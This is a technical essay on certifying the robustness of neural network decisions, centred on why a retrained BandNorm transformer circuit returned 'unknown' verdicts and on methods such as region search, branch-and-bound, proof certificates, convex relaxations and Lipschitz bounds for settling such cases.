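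| Dimensions | Chance that no sign is at risk, ε = 0.01 | Chance that no sign is at risk, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79% | 98% |
| 64 | 36% | 90% |
| 768 | about 4 in a million | 29% |

The GPT-2-scale models in Somani's paper have width 768. Under these assumptions, a model of that width would almost never pass the branch check at a radius where a tiny model often would, and it would still fail on most inputs at a tenth of that radius.

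Real activations don't follow these assumptions. Centred coordinates sum to zero, so they can't be independent, and training introduces much stronger dependencies. Their scale also matters, because if the typical coordinate were ten times smaller, the same ε would put about ten times as many signs at risk.

Different inputs aren't independent of each other either. If they were, the chance that all 128 inputs of one task passed at ε = 0.01 in 16 dimensions would be about 4 in 100 trillion. Both of Somani's first circuits passed at that radius, so either their residuals were very unlike independent normal draws or the verifier did not count every sign. In the retrained model, the check failed on exactly 64 of the 128 inputs in each task. Somani takes this to suggest that the failures are linked to classes of input rather than random noise.

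The calculation also leaves out the other comparisons in a BandNorm branch. With 768 coordinates, half of them positive, a perturbation of size 0.01 can change the mass of a side by up to 3.84. A mass inside the band passes the check only if it is more than 3.84 from both limits, so the band must be more than 7.68 wide. Outside the band, the comparisons in the projection or the lift add further conditions.

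### Other causes of "unknown"

A verifier can also return "unknown" because its bound on the margin is too loose. This happened in the toy case of the first section, where bounding each term separately gave −2 for a margin that is never below 1. Troxell and colleagues designed some of their networks to provoke this. In one design, pairs of ReLUs receive the same number plus two different constants, and the network uses the difference between their outputs. This difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two outputs separately can get a negative lower bound for it. A tighter bound can succeed in such cases. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, argue that any method that scales to large networks has to accept some failures of this kind, because complete methods take too long in the worst case.

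A complete method may also run out of time. Croce and colleagues gave an exact solver 120 seconds for each of 1,000 digit images. On a plainly trained network, it ran for almost 2,000 minutes, close to the limit for all the images, and left nearly all of them undecided. On networks trained to have larger regions, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled almost every image. With a longer time limit, the solver could in principle have settled the rest.

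When the branch check fails, the procedure lacks information about the other branches that the ball may reach. More time would not help, because the procedure makes one pass through the layer with a fixed amount of arithmetic, and a second run would give the same result. A tighter margin bound would not help either, because the margin formula is already exact inside the traced branch.

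## What an "unknown" verdict does and does not say

The two circuits in Somani's first BandNorm network passed the robustness check at ε = 0.01. Somani then retrained a network with the same intended architecture, and the verifier returned `UNKNOWN_BRANCH_UNSTABLE` for both tasks. The May 2026 version of the paper had listed "unknown" as a possible outcome in an appendix and in its limitations, and the July revision reported a real case.

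Somani ran the check at radii of 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. At every radius, 64 of the 128 inputs in each task were branch-unstable, and Somani found no perturbation that changed a decision.

An input that is branch-unstable at radius 0.001 is also branch-unstable at 0.01, because the larger ball around it contains the smaller one. The same 64 inputs must therefore have failed at all four radii. The distance to the nearest branch boundary, d_B, is at most 0.001 for these inputs and more than 0.01 for the other 64. No input in either task has d_B between those values.

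### What the counts establish

One unknown input leaves the property undecided for the whole domain, so each circuit would get an "unknown" verdict with 127 proofs and one failure, just as it does with 64 of each. The results for individual inputs contain more information than this verdict.

For the 64 branch-stable inputs, the margin check gives either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. The verifier found no counterexamples, so these inputs are robust at ε = 0.01, provided it ran the margin check on each of them. The other 64 have neither a proof nor a counterexample, so each task has between 64 and 128 robust inputs.

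In general, if a verifier proves V of N inputs robust and refutes R of them, then

V/N ≤ share of inputs that are robust ≤ (N − R)/N.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the robust share is the share of unknowns. Here the robust share is between 50% and 100%. It is correct to report that "we proved half of the inputs robust at ε = 0.01". Reporting that "the circuit is 50% robust" wrongly counts every unknown as a failure, and reporting that "the circuit is robust, since no attack succeeded" wrongly counts every unknown as robust.

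A search for violations can only lower the upper end, by moving an input from unknown to refuted. If it finds nothing, neither end changes.

How much a failed search should reassure us depends on the search method. Suppose the margin is affine in a 64-dimensional perturbation, with coefficients of equal size, and the decision flips only in the last tenth of the way from the center of the cube to its worst corner. The region where the decision flips then takes up less than one part in 10⁵⁶ of the cube's volume, so a billion random samples would almost certainly miss it. A search that moves every coordinate against the sign of its coefficient reaches the corner in one step.

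Following the slope works so well there because the margin is affine. Near a branch boundary, it can lead away from a violation. Suppose the margin in the steep one-dimensional example from the previous section is instead 2 − r for r ≥ 0 and still 2 + 500r for r < 0, again with r = 0.004 and ε = 0.01. At 0.004 the margin falls as r rises, so a search that follows the slope goes up to 0.014, finds a margin of 1.986 and stops. It misses the violation on the other side of the boundary, where the margin is −1 at r = −0.006. This can happen only at branch-unstable inputs, so a search there should start from several points and try both sides of the comparison at risk.

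### A count that does not grow with the radius

If the 64 failures came from random closeness to branch boundaries, the count should have risen with ε. If the boundaries are scattered independently around the inputs, the chance that a ball touches none of them falls exponentially with its radius. So if half the inputs are clear of every boundary at ε = 0.01, about 93% (0.5 to the power 0.1) should be clear at ε = 0.001. The table compares this model, fitted to the count at ε = 0.01, with Somani's results.

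| ε | Branch-unstable inputs, found | Branch-unstable inputs, expected from random closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 64 of 128 | 9 of 128 |
| 0.0025 | 64 of 128 | 20 of 128 |
| 0.005 | 64 of 128 | 37 of 128 |
| 0.01 | 64 of 128 | 64 of 128 |

Fitting to the count at ε = 0.001 does no better, since essentially all 128 inputs should then be unstable at 0.01.

Somani's suggestion that the failures follow some class of input is a conjecture. The sweep rules out the simplest explanation based on chance, but it doesn't show which inputs belong to the class or why they are so close to a boundary.

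These circuits have only a few edges, so perhaps little information about the input reaches the final residual. If the quotation circuit's residual depended only on whether the opening mark was single or double, the 128 inputs would produce only two residuals, and all inputs with the same opening mark would pass or fail together. If the inputs were also split evenly between the two marks and only one of the residuals lay near a boundary, exactly 64 would fail.

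In that case the sweep would effectively have tested only two points per task. Under the scattered-boundary picture, the probability that one of two residuals lies within 0.001 of a boundary while the other lies more than 0.01 from every boundary is at most 7%, however densely the boundaries are packed. That is low but does not rule out chance. The second task adds less evidence than it seems to, because both circuits come from the same network.

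Some simple diagnostics would test these explanations. The most useful is to record which comparison is at risk for each unstable input, using the list of comparisons the implementation has already built. If the same coordinate is close to zero for all 64 inputs, the instability has a single cause, which may be harmless because a sign change alone leaves BandNorm's formula unchanged inside the band. A mass close to a band limit would matter more.

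One could also tabulate the failures by input feature, starting with the opening token. If every failure has the same opening token, that supports Somani's conjecture. An even split between the two tokens would mean that another feature, or none, is responsible. Counting the distinct final residuals would show whether the 128 inputs are 128 separate cases. Training more seeds would show whether "exactly half" is typical of the design or a chance result of one run.

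### How much the seed matters

Somani describes two runs of the small BandNorm network, one whose circuits verified and one whose circuits did not. With one success in two runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 99%, so these runs provide almost no information about how often the design yields a verifiable circuit.

A larger experiment on other networks shows how much results can vary between seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They ran α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly verifier competition from 2021 to 2025, on the same 100 test images for each network, with ℓ∞ balls around each image and a five-minute limit per image. Certified robustness here is the percentage of those images for which the verifier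 found a proof.

| ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points across the same ten networks. The comparison is a little unfair because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. The spread in certified robustness is also larger because the mean falls steeply, by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points could therefore come from networks whose typical certified radii differ by roughly 0.001, or about 15%. Still, certified robustness at a fixed radius can be very high for one seed and very low for another.

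They repeated the experiment on images of the surface of Mars, where the task is to detect frost. The spread was smaller there, between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on ε. They also looked up the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, well below the 28.9 points for the digits. (For Mars, the 11.8 points was not significantly larger than 9.85.)

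None of this explains Somani's retrain. Le and Cao verified whole image classifiers and perturbed their input, while Somani perturbed the last internal vector of a tiny transformer circuit. α,β-CROWN combines bounds on the network's output with a search that splits the problem into cases, so crossing a branch boundary doesn't stop it. When it gives no answer, it has usually run out of time, and a longer limit might help. Somani's check stops at the boundary whatever the time limit. As ε grows, the share of digits that α,β-CROWN proves robust falls steeply, while Somani's count stays flat.

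The image results are also ambiguous because Le and Cao give the number of verified images but don't separate counterexamples from timeouts. A seed with few verified images may have produced a fragile network or a robust one that is hard to verify.

### "The proof is about this checkpoint"

A certificate covers a single checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights), and only for the declared domain, candidate tokens, perturbation norm and radius. The "unknown" verdict on the retrained network therefore does not invalidate Somani's original certificate, which still holds for the original weights. That certificate never covered a retrained network, even one with the same architecture and training data.

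Le and Cao object to training many seeds and keeping one that verifies. They reject the defence that this is fine because verification concerns a specific model. First, it means tuning the random seed after seeing the verification results, which they consider unsound methodology. Second, if changing the seed can produce a massive gain, the gain gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of its task.

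The defence is right about the proof itself. If a sound verifier proves the property for the twentieth network, that network has the property, however many others were trained. Selection inflates a test score, because the best of twenty scores is partly luck, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. Someone who intends to use exactly that checkpoint, on inputs from exactly that domain, can reasonably choose it because of the proof.

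Reporting only a verifiable circuit can mislead when the claim is about the training method or the architecture. If only one seed in ten yields a verifiable circuit, training twenty seeds gives an 88% chance of finding at least one, and a paper that presented only that circuit would make the design look far more reliable than it is. The selected circuit may also be unusual in other ways, which matters if the aim is to learn how transformers of this kind usually solve the task.

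Selecting a seed by its verified results can also mislead about inputs outside the verified set. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and asked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the digits the correlation was at least 0.966 at every radius, so a good seed was also better on images not used to choose it. For the Mars images it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. They conclude that one can't rely on a seed's good results carrying over to other images. That seems right as a warning, but ten networks are too few to measure a weak correlation. A 95% confidence interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

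### Testing the verifier on known answers

On an ordinary benchmark, it's hard to tell whether an "unknown" comes from a weak verifier or a fragile network, because nobody knows the right answer. Troxell and colleagues point out that when no tool in the yearly competition finds a valid counterexample, the scoring treats the instance as robust. Their benchmark, VeriStress-GT, avoids this assumption by using 225 of the provably robust instances mentioned in the previous section, so any failure to verify one is due to the verifier.

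In one group of 14 instances, the network's ReLUs come in pairs, and at every point of the ball at least one ReLU in each pair is active. As with the paired design in the previous section, a tool that treats the two ReLUs separately gets too loose a bound. With ten minutes per instance, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. All four tools proved every instance on 50 convolutional networks that shrink perturbations layer by layer. On 90 instances from ordinary networks trained on digits, the five tools tested each settled between 35 and 47, and the scores alone don't show why they failed on the rest.

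Tests with known answers also reveal wrong verdicts. When Troxell and colleagues set ε to 0.999 times a network's exact robustness radius, several verifiers wrongly reported the network as non-robust because of problems with numerical tolerances. The implementation bug made a popular verifier report "robust" for networks that were not, and the researchers found it only when they tested instances with ε above the exact radius. A good test set therefore needs non-robust networks as well as robust ones.

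For timeouts on ordinary networks, the paper suggests measuring features of each instance, such as the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of a crude bound, and the share of ReLUs that can switch within the ball. In the set of 90, the crude bound was several orders of magnitude looser on sixteen instances than on the others. The paper takes this as a sign that loose bounds were the main obstacle there, which is a reason to work on the verifier before concluding that the network is at fault.

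The same approach would work for BandNorm. Take the four-dimensional example from the earlier sections, with its unembedding and a band from 0.5 to 2, but change the centred residual to

c = (1.1, 0.0005, −0.4, −0.7005).

As before, the masses stay inside the band up to ε = 0.3. The margin starts at 3.201 and stays above 1.7, so the input is provably robust at that radius. But the second coordinate can change sign at ε ≈ 0.0003, so a verifier that requires every sign to stay fixed returns "unknown" at all four of Somani's radii. If half the inputs in a domain were like this one and the rest lay far from every boundary, the sweep would give the same flat count on a perfectly robust circuit.

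A flat count doesn't prove the retrained circuits are robust, since a fragile circuit could also produce one. An implementer could run the verifier on this input and on a similar one whose decision does flip just past the boundary, to see whether the output distinguishes the two.

### A template for reporting results

A report should give the three verdicts separately, with counts that add up to the size of the domain. The right-hand column fills in the template for the retrained quotation circuit, assuming the margin check ran on every branch-stable input.

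| Entry | What to record | Retrained quotation circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Network | checkpoint, number of seeds trained, how the authors chose this one | matched BandNorm retrain |
| Property | domain size, candidate tokens, perturbation norm, ε | 128 inputs, single or double quotation mark, ℓ∞, ε = 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Verified | number of inputs with a proof | 64 |
| Refuted | number of inputs with a counterexample, each confirmed by running the network | 0 |
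| Unknown | number of inputs with neither, split by cause: branch-unstable, loose bound, timeout | 64, all branch-unstable |
| Search on the unknowns | method, number of attempts, smallest margin reached | no violation found |
| Whole domain | "verified" if every input is verified, "refuted" if any input is refuted, otherwise "unknown" | unknown |

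## Certifying across branch boundaries with normalization kept

The branch check left 64 inputs undecided in each of Somani's retrained circuits. Settling such an input requires a proof that also covers the far side of the boundary. The proof can check every piece the ball reaches, or bound how far the margin can fall regardless of the piece. A final LayerNorm has no pieces, so a more direct argument is possible. Retraining can also move the inputs away from the boundaries, and like the other approaches, it keeps the normalization layer.

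### Merging branches that share a formula

BandNorm allows a repair that takes little compute and is worth trying first. The signs of the centred coordinates don't affect the output inside the band, so the proof needs only the mass, which is half the sum of the centred coordinates' absolute values. A perturbation of size ε can change the mass by at most εd/2, whichever signs flip, and the worst perturbation raises half of the coordinates and lowers the other half. If the mass is more than εd/2 from both band limits, one affine formula holds throughout the ball, and the margin check is exact.

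The test input from the previous section fails at all four of Somani's radii if every sign has to stay fixed, but it passes the merged check up to ε = 0.3. The merged check fails when the mass lies outside the band or close to a limit.

### Searching the neighbouring regions

Near a band limit the formula does change at the boundary, so one has to examine the pieces beyond it. Croce and colleagues mention checking neighbouring regions as a way to improve their certified radius. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) builds this idea into a complete search procedure for ReLU networks. The procedure keeps a queue of regions, initially containing only the traced branch, and processes each region as follows.

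1. Compute the region's affine formula and its comparisons. The recorded outcomes are enough for this, so no input from the region is necessary.
2. For each competitor, find the point closest to r at which the formula gives a tie. If it is less than ε away, run the network there. If the decision changes or ties, return that point as a counterexample. Otherwise, return "unknown".
3. For each comparison, compute how far r is from the place where the outcome flips. If the distance is less than ε, add the region with that one outcome reversed to the queue, unless the search has already covered it.

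When the queue is empty, the procedure returns "verified". Every distance starts from the original r and is computed by the same division as d_B and d_D, so the procedure needs no solver.

An empty queue proves that no perturbation smaller than ε changes the decision. If one did, the straight line from r to the perturbed point would cross each region boundary at a point less than ε from r, so step 3 would have queued every region along the line. In the region where the decision first changes, the line would pass through a tie less than ε from r, so step 2 would have stopped the search before the queue emptied.

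The line might cross two boundaries at once. In a ReLU network, a slightly different line usually crosses them at separate points. In BandNorm, the two sides have equal masses and reach a band limit together on every line. An implementation should therefore reverse both outcomes together. Otherwise, the search will pass through a combination that no residual produces and may find a meaningless tie there.

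On the one-dimensional example, with r = 0.004 and ε = 0.01, the search covers two regions. The first has its tie at −2, which is 2.004 away, and a boundary at 0, which is 0.004 away. The second has its tie at −4. Both ties are more than ε away, so the input is verified. For the steep version, where the margin is 2 + 500r for r < 0, the search finds the tie at −0.004 and returns a counterexample.

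The "unknown" case appears in the original example once ε is larger than 2.004. At ε = 3, the first region's formula ties at −2, which is within the ball. But −2 lies outside that region, and the network's real margin there is 1. In one dimension, this rules out a tie inside the region. In several dimensions, the tie points form a plane, and the plane's closest point to r may lie outside the region while another part of the plane runs through both the region and the ball. The projection alone therefore can't establish whether the region contains a tie within the ball. As a result, the search proves radii only up to 2.004, although the true radius is 4.004.

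Fromherz and colleagues ran the procedure on 100 test images per network, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds per image. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units, it proved 79 images robust, found 9 counterexamples, returned "unknown" for 5 and ran out of time on 7. GeoCert, an exact method, ran out of time on 42 of the same images. With nine hidden layers, the procedure had 37 timeouts and 3 unknowns, so the number of regions was a bigger obstacle than ambiguous ties. These counts come from a variant that keeps searching after an ambiguous tie, in case it finds a real counterexample elsewhere. Over four networks, this reduced the unknowns from 40 images in 400 to 15.

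For Somani's circuits, the amount of computation depends on how many comparisons are at risk for each unstable input, which the sweep results don't include. If only one is at risk, the search visits two regions per input and would probably settle all 64 in each task.

### Branch-and-bound

Region search fails on an ambiguous tie because it never combines a region's inequalities, as branch-and-bound does. Most modern verifiers use branch-and-bound, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a loop over subproblems. Each subproblem consists of the ball and fixed outcomes for some comparisons, and the first fixes none.

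1. Compute a lower bound on the margin in the subproblem. If it is positive, close the subproblem.
2. Otherwise, run the network at the point where the bound is lowest. If the property fails there, return the point as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a comparison that can still go either way, and replace the subproblem with two, one for each outcome.

If every subproblem closes, the verdict is "verified".

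The method is complete for piecewise-affine networks because they contain finitely many comparisons. Each split fixes the outcome of one more, so every path through the tree eventually reaches a subproblem with no open comparisons. In that subproblem the margin is affine and the conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program finds the margin's exact minimum. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), one can construct a counterexample from any subproblem whose bound is still negative after all the splits.

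The final step has to use the subproblem's own inequalities. In the one-dimensional example at ε = 3, the ball runs from −2.996 to 3.004. Over the whole ball, the formula 2 + r falls to −0.996, which is the false alarm that stopped region search. Where r ≥ 0, its minimum is 2. Where r < 0, the formula is 2 + 0.5r, and its minimum is 0.502. Both minima are positive, so both subproblems close. The same calculation works for every ε below 4.004.

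A proof requires every leaf of the tree to close, because the leaves divide up the ball and a violating perturbation could lie in the only one still open. In the steep version at ε = 0.01, the leaf r ≥ 0 closes with a minimum margin of 2, but the leaf r < 0 contains a margin of −1. A run that times out with 4,095 of 4,096 leaves closed therefore returns "unknown".

If N comparisons can change inside the ball, there can be up to 2ᴺ cases, so the number of cases can grow very quickly with the radius. Under the simple random model used earlier for a BandNorm layer of width 768, about 12 signs are at risk at ε = 0.01, which allows 4,096 combinations. At ε = 0.1, about 122 signs are at risk, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶. For BandNorm, merging the branches that share a formula removes many of these combinations, but the comparisons in the projection remain.

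Good verifiers close most subproblems long before they have fixed every comparison, and recent work aims to make them close sooner. One line of research concerns which comparison to split. Li, Song and Li choose splits by how much the verifier overestimates each ReLU's output at the point where the bound is lowest. They give an example with two ReLUs that influence the output equally, one with inputs from −2 to 18 and the other with inputs from −4 to 4. If the bound is lowest where the first input is 8 and the second is 0, the verifier overestimates the first output by 1 and the second by 2. Splitting the second ReLU therefore removes more of the error, even though its input range is narrower.

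Another line of research reuses closed subproblems. Zhou and colleagues describe a subproblem that closes once ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. No counterexample anywhere in the search tree can then have both inactive. They write z = 1 for an active ReLU and z = 0 for an inactive one, and add the inequality z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 to all remaining subproblems, which can tighten the bounds before the search has split on either ReLU.

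Splitting on comparisons is enough here because the perturbation enters after all the attention layers. If it entered earlier, the verifier would also have to handle the products between vectors in attention. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, these products make transformers extremely difficult to verify.

### Certificates for a whole case tree

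A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a "verified" verdict from a long search is harder to trust because it depends on a large program that has split the problem into thousands of cases. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a small separate program can check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of proof, a tree that copies the verifier's search tree. Each internal node records a case split, and each leaf holds a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combine the leaf's inequalities into an obvious contradiction.

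The certificate for the one-dimensional example is short enough to write out. At ε = 0.01, r lies between −0.006 and 0.014, and the proof must show that the margin is positive throughout that range. It splits on the sign of r.

- In the leaf r ≥ 0, the claim is 2 + r ≤ 0, or r ≤ −2. The leaf's own condition is −r ≤ 0. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2.
- In the leaf r ≤ 0, the claim is 0.5r ≤ −2. The ball gives −r ≤ 0.006. Adding half of the second inequality to the first gives 0 ≤ −1.997.

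The certificate consists of one split and two pairs of multipliers, (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The checker only has to multiply and add fractions and confirm that each leaf ends in a contradiction.

It must also confirm that the cases cover everything. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a proof rule for this: if the children's regions exactly divide the parent's, closing all the children closes the parent. The paper proves its rules and outlines experiments but reports no results from them. For BandNorm, a complete list of cases would cover the mass below, inside and above the band, and then the possible sets of survivors.

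A certificate is reliable only if its checker is. Marabou, a solver-based verifier, can produce certificates, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a general format for solver proofs, and includes a proof that the case split is sound. Certificates can still be very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which may be exponential in the number of neurons.

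### Bounding the margin with convex relaxations

A single lower bound that holds on both sides of the boundary also avoids case distinctions. To find one, a convex relaxation replaces each kink with a simpler shape that contains it. For y = max(x, 0) with x between −1 and 1, the usual shape is the triangle given by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2. A linear program then finds the lowest margin over the enlarged set. If this margin is positive, the property holds, because the enlarged set contains every value the network can actually take.

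On the one-dimensional example, the triangle relaxation does not reduce the certified radius. The relaxed margin is lowest at the left end of the ball, where the triangles narrow to the exact value, so the relaxation also certifies every radius below 4.004.

The triangle relaxation can be too loose even with two inputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the maximum of x₁ and x₂ on the unit square, computed as x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The true upper limit is 1, but the triangle allows 1.5 because it doesn't account for x₂ being unable to be large when x₁ − x₂ is. A multi-neuron relaxation uses constraints that involve several neurons at once, and one such constraint gives the exact limit of 1.

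This raises the question of whether enough joint constraints would always give the exact answer. Mao and colleagues prove that they would not, and a small network shows why. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

u₁ = max(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0)

u₂ = max(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0)

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 1. If either is zero, its term in f is 1. The smallest value of f is therefore 1.

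The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where f is 0. No input reaches (1, 1), but a convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't exclude it, however many neurons of that layer it relaxes jointly. Its lower bound for f is therefore at most 0, so a verifier relying on it would return "unknown" for the true property that f is at least 0.5.

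Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Joint constraints over several consecutive layers don't solve the problem in general either, because inserting layers that copy their input can push the informative layers too far apart to be covered together. A joint relaxation of all the layers would be exact, but Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation covering any smaller fixed fraction of the layers fails on some networks.

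The theorem shows that every such method fails on some network, but a given BandNorm circuit need not be one of them. A single final BandNorm is a short computation, so a relaxation is a sensible first attempt. If the bound is negative but running the network at the bound's worst point gives a harmless result, that is a sign the bound was too loose. Splitting then helps, because the relaxation becomes exact once it no longer has to fill in gaps between pieces. Mao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, splitting with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more leaves than splitting with single-neuron ones, though the computation that relaxation requires may cancel the advantage.

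Relaxations can also handle LayerNorm. LeanDojo's *TransformerEncoderVerify*, written in the proof language Lean, checks bound certificates for a small transformer-like block with softmax and LayerNorm.

### A Lipschitz bound for BandNorm

A cruder bound needs only a limit on how fast the margin can change, called a Lipschitz constant. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 1 above zero and 0.5 below. The margin at 0.004 is 2.004 and can't fall faster than 1 per unit of distance, so the decision is safe up to a radius of 2.004. The steep version has slope 500 below zero, which reduces the certified radius to 2.004/500, or about 0.004, while the true radius is 0.008. One steep piece anywhere loosens the bound, even for inputs far from it.

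BandNorm has such a bound wherever its lift does not act. The derivation is ours, not Somani's, and uses only the steps of the layer. Let a be the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows, let P subtract the mean, and let w = P(γ ⊙ a). The margin is then w·z plus a constant, where z = p′ − n′ is the recombined vector. We track the ℓ2 distance between the perturbed and unperturbed values as a perturbation η passes through the layer.

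1. The perturbation has length at most √d·ε, and centring never makes a vector longer.
2. Splitting c into p and n never increases the distance. A coordinate that moves from s > 0 to −t < 0 travels s + t. Its two parts move from (s, 0) to (0, t), a distance of √(s² + t²), which is no more than s + t. A coordinate that keeps its sign moves the same distance as before.
3. Projecting p and n onto the ℓ1 ball never increases the distance, because the ball is convex. This covers sides inside the band too, since they are their own projections.
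4. Taking the difference p′ − n′ increases the distance by at most a factor of √2.

The margin changes by at most the length of w times the change in z, so it falls by at most

√2 · √d · ε · ‖P(γ ⊙ a)‖₂.

The decision is safe if the margin at r is larger than this. The argument needs every point in the ball to have a mass of at least L, which holds if the mass at r exceeds L by at least εd/2. Below L, it would need a constant for the lift, which depends on a rule that Somani doesn't spell out.

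The factor √2 is unnecessary. The vectors whose positive and negative parts each have mass at most U form a convex set. In the point of this set closest to c, no coordinate has the opposite sign to the corresponding coordinate of c, so the positive and negative parts can be projected separately. BandNorm computes z this way, which makes steps 2 to 4 a single projection onto a convex set. Such a projection never increases distances, and the margin therefore falls by at most √d·ε·‖w‖₂.

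In the four-dimensional example, w = (1.75, −0.25, 0.75, −2.25) and the margin is 3.0. The length of w is about 2.96 and √d is 2, so by the Lipschitz bound the margin falls by at most 5.92ε and stays positive up to ε ≈ 0.51. With the factor √2, the limit would be 0.36. The mass of 1.1 reaches the lower limit of 0.5 at ε = 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3 with or without that factor. The merged check also gives 0.3 here, but its result depends on the upper limit U. Lowering U from 2 to 1.2 reduces the merged check's radius to 0.05, while the Lipschitz bound still gives 0.3.

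The Lipschitz method can be looser than the exact formula inside a branch because it uses √d·‖w‖₂ in place of ‖w‖₁, the sum of absolute values. The two are equal when all entries of w have the same absolute value. If the entries look like draws from a normal distribution centered at zero, √d·‖w‖₂ is about 25% larger. If only 8 of 768 entries are nonzero and they have equal absolute values, it is almost ten times larger, so the method suits margins that depend on many coordinates. The check can avoid square roots by comparing squares, m² > d·ε²·‖w‖₂², in exact fractions.

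### Using the scale of a final LayerNorm

LayerNorm's division and square root, which are awkward for a solver, cause little trouble for final-residual robustness because the decision depends only on the sign of each margin, and multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign. The derivation below is also ours.

With a final LayerNorm, the margin of the chosen token over a competitor is

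m(r) = (γ ⊙ a)·Pr / σ(r) + κ,

where κ = a·β + b_y − b_t collects all the constant terms. Multiplying by σ(r), which is positive, gives

g(r) = (γ ⊙ a)·Pr + κσ(r).

The decision is safe against this competitor exactly when g stays positive throughout the ball. The first term is the linear function w·r, with w = P(γ ⊙ a) as before. The rest depends on the sign of κ.

If κ = 0, the square root vanishes, the decision is linear in r, and the exact radius is w·r/‖w‖₁. A network with no learned shift β and no constants in the unembedding always has κ = 0, and an implementer can compute the radius in exact fractions.

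If κ is positive, g is convex because the standard deviation is a convex function of r. Every local minimum of a convex function over a cube is global, so a numerical solver can approximate the exact radius as closely as desired. Replacing σ with its tangent at r and dividing as in the linear case gives a bound that takes less computation. The bound is valid because a convex function never falls below its tangent.

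If κ is negative, g is concave and its minimum lies at one of the cube's 2ᵈ corners. A bound avoids searching all of them. The standard deviation is the length of Pr divided by √d, so a perturbation whose coordinates are at most ε in size can raise it by at most ε. The margin is therefore safe if g(r) > ε(‖w‖₁ + |κ|).

As an example, let r = (2, 0, −1, −1), γ = 1 in every coordinate and a = (1, 0, −1, 0), and set LayerNorm's stabilizing constant to 0. Both r and a have mean zero, so w = a, w·r = 3 and ‖w‖₁ = 2. The standard deviation of r is √1.5 ≈ 1.225.

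| κ | g(r) | Certified radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.612 | 3.612/2.408 = 1.5 (tangent) | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.388 | 2.388/2.5 = 0.955 | about 1.174 |

Trying all 16 corners gives the exact radius for κ = −0.5. For κ = 0.5, the perturbation (−1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) makes all four coordinates equal, and the decision can flip just beyond it, so the tangent bound is exact here.

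The three arguments still hold with a nonzero stabilizing constant, because σ remains convex and still rises by at most ε. They also hold for RMSNorm if the centring is omitted. When κ is nonzero, σ(r) is usually irrational, so an exact check can replace it with a fraction slightly above it for negative κ or slightly below it for positive κ.

Whether the argument applies depends on where the perturbation enters. A normalization layer in the middle of the network feeds its output into attention and MLPs, and the residual adds the unscaled vector back in, so one can't multiply the scale away at the end. But only the last layer matters for the property that Somani's verifier could not settle, and a plain LayerNorm there would have avoided the branches that BandNorm introduced.

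### Training inputs away from the boundaries

The remaining option is to keep the simple branch check and train the network to pass it. Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for every training input:

max(0, 1 − d_B/t_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/t_D).

Here t_B and t_D are target distances, and d_D is negative when the network misclassifies the input. The penalty is zero once the input is at least t_B from the nearest branch boundary and t_D from the decision boundary. In practice, the method averages the penalty over several of the nearest boundaries and reduces that number during training, because moving only the nearest one is slow.

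Training needs to push branch boundaries away from the inputs, as well as the decision boundary. This helps other verifiers as well as the branch check, because many of them work well only when most activations stay on one side of zero throughout the ball. Fromherz and colleagues could run region search on convolutional networks only after training of this general kind. On a network for small colour images, trained with the ReLU Stability penalty, the search settled all 100 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, with a median time of 0.058 seconds, while an exact solver ran out of time on all of them.

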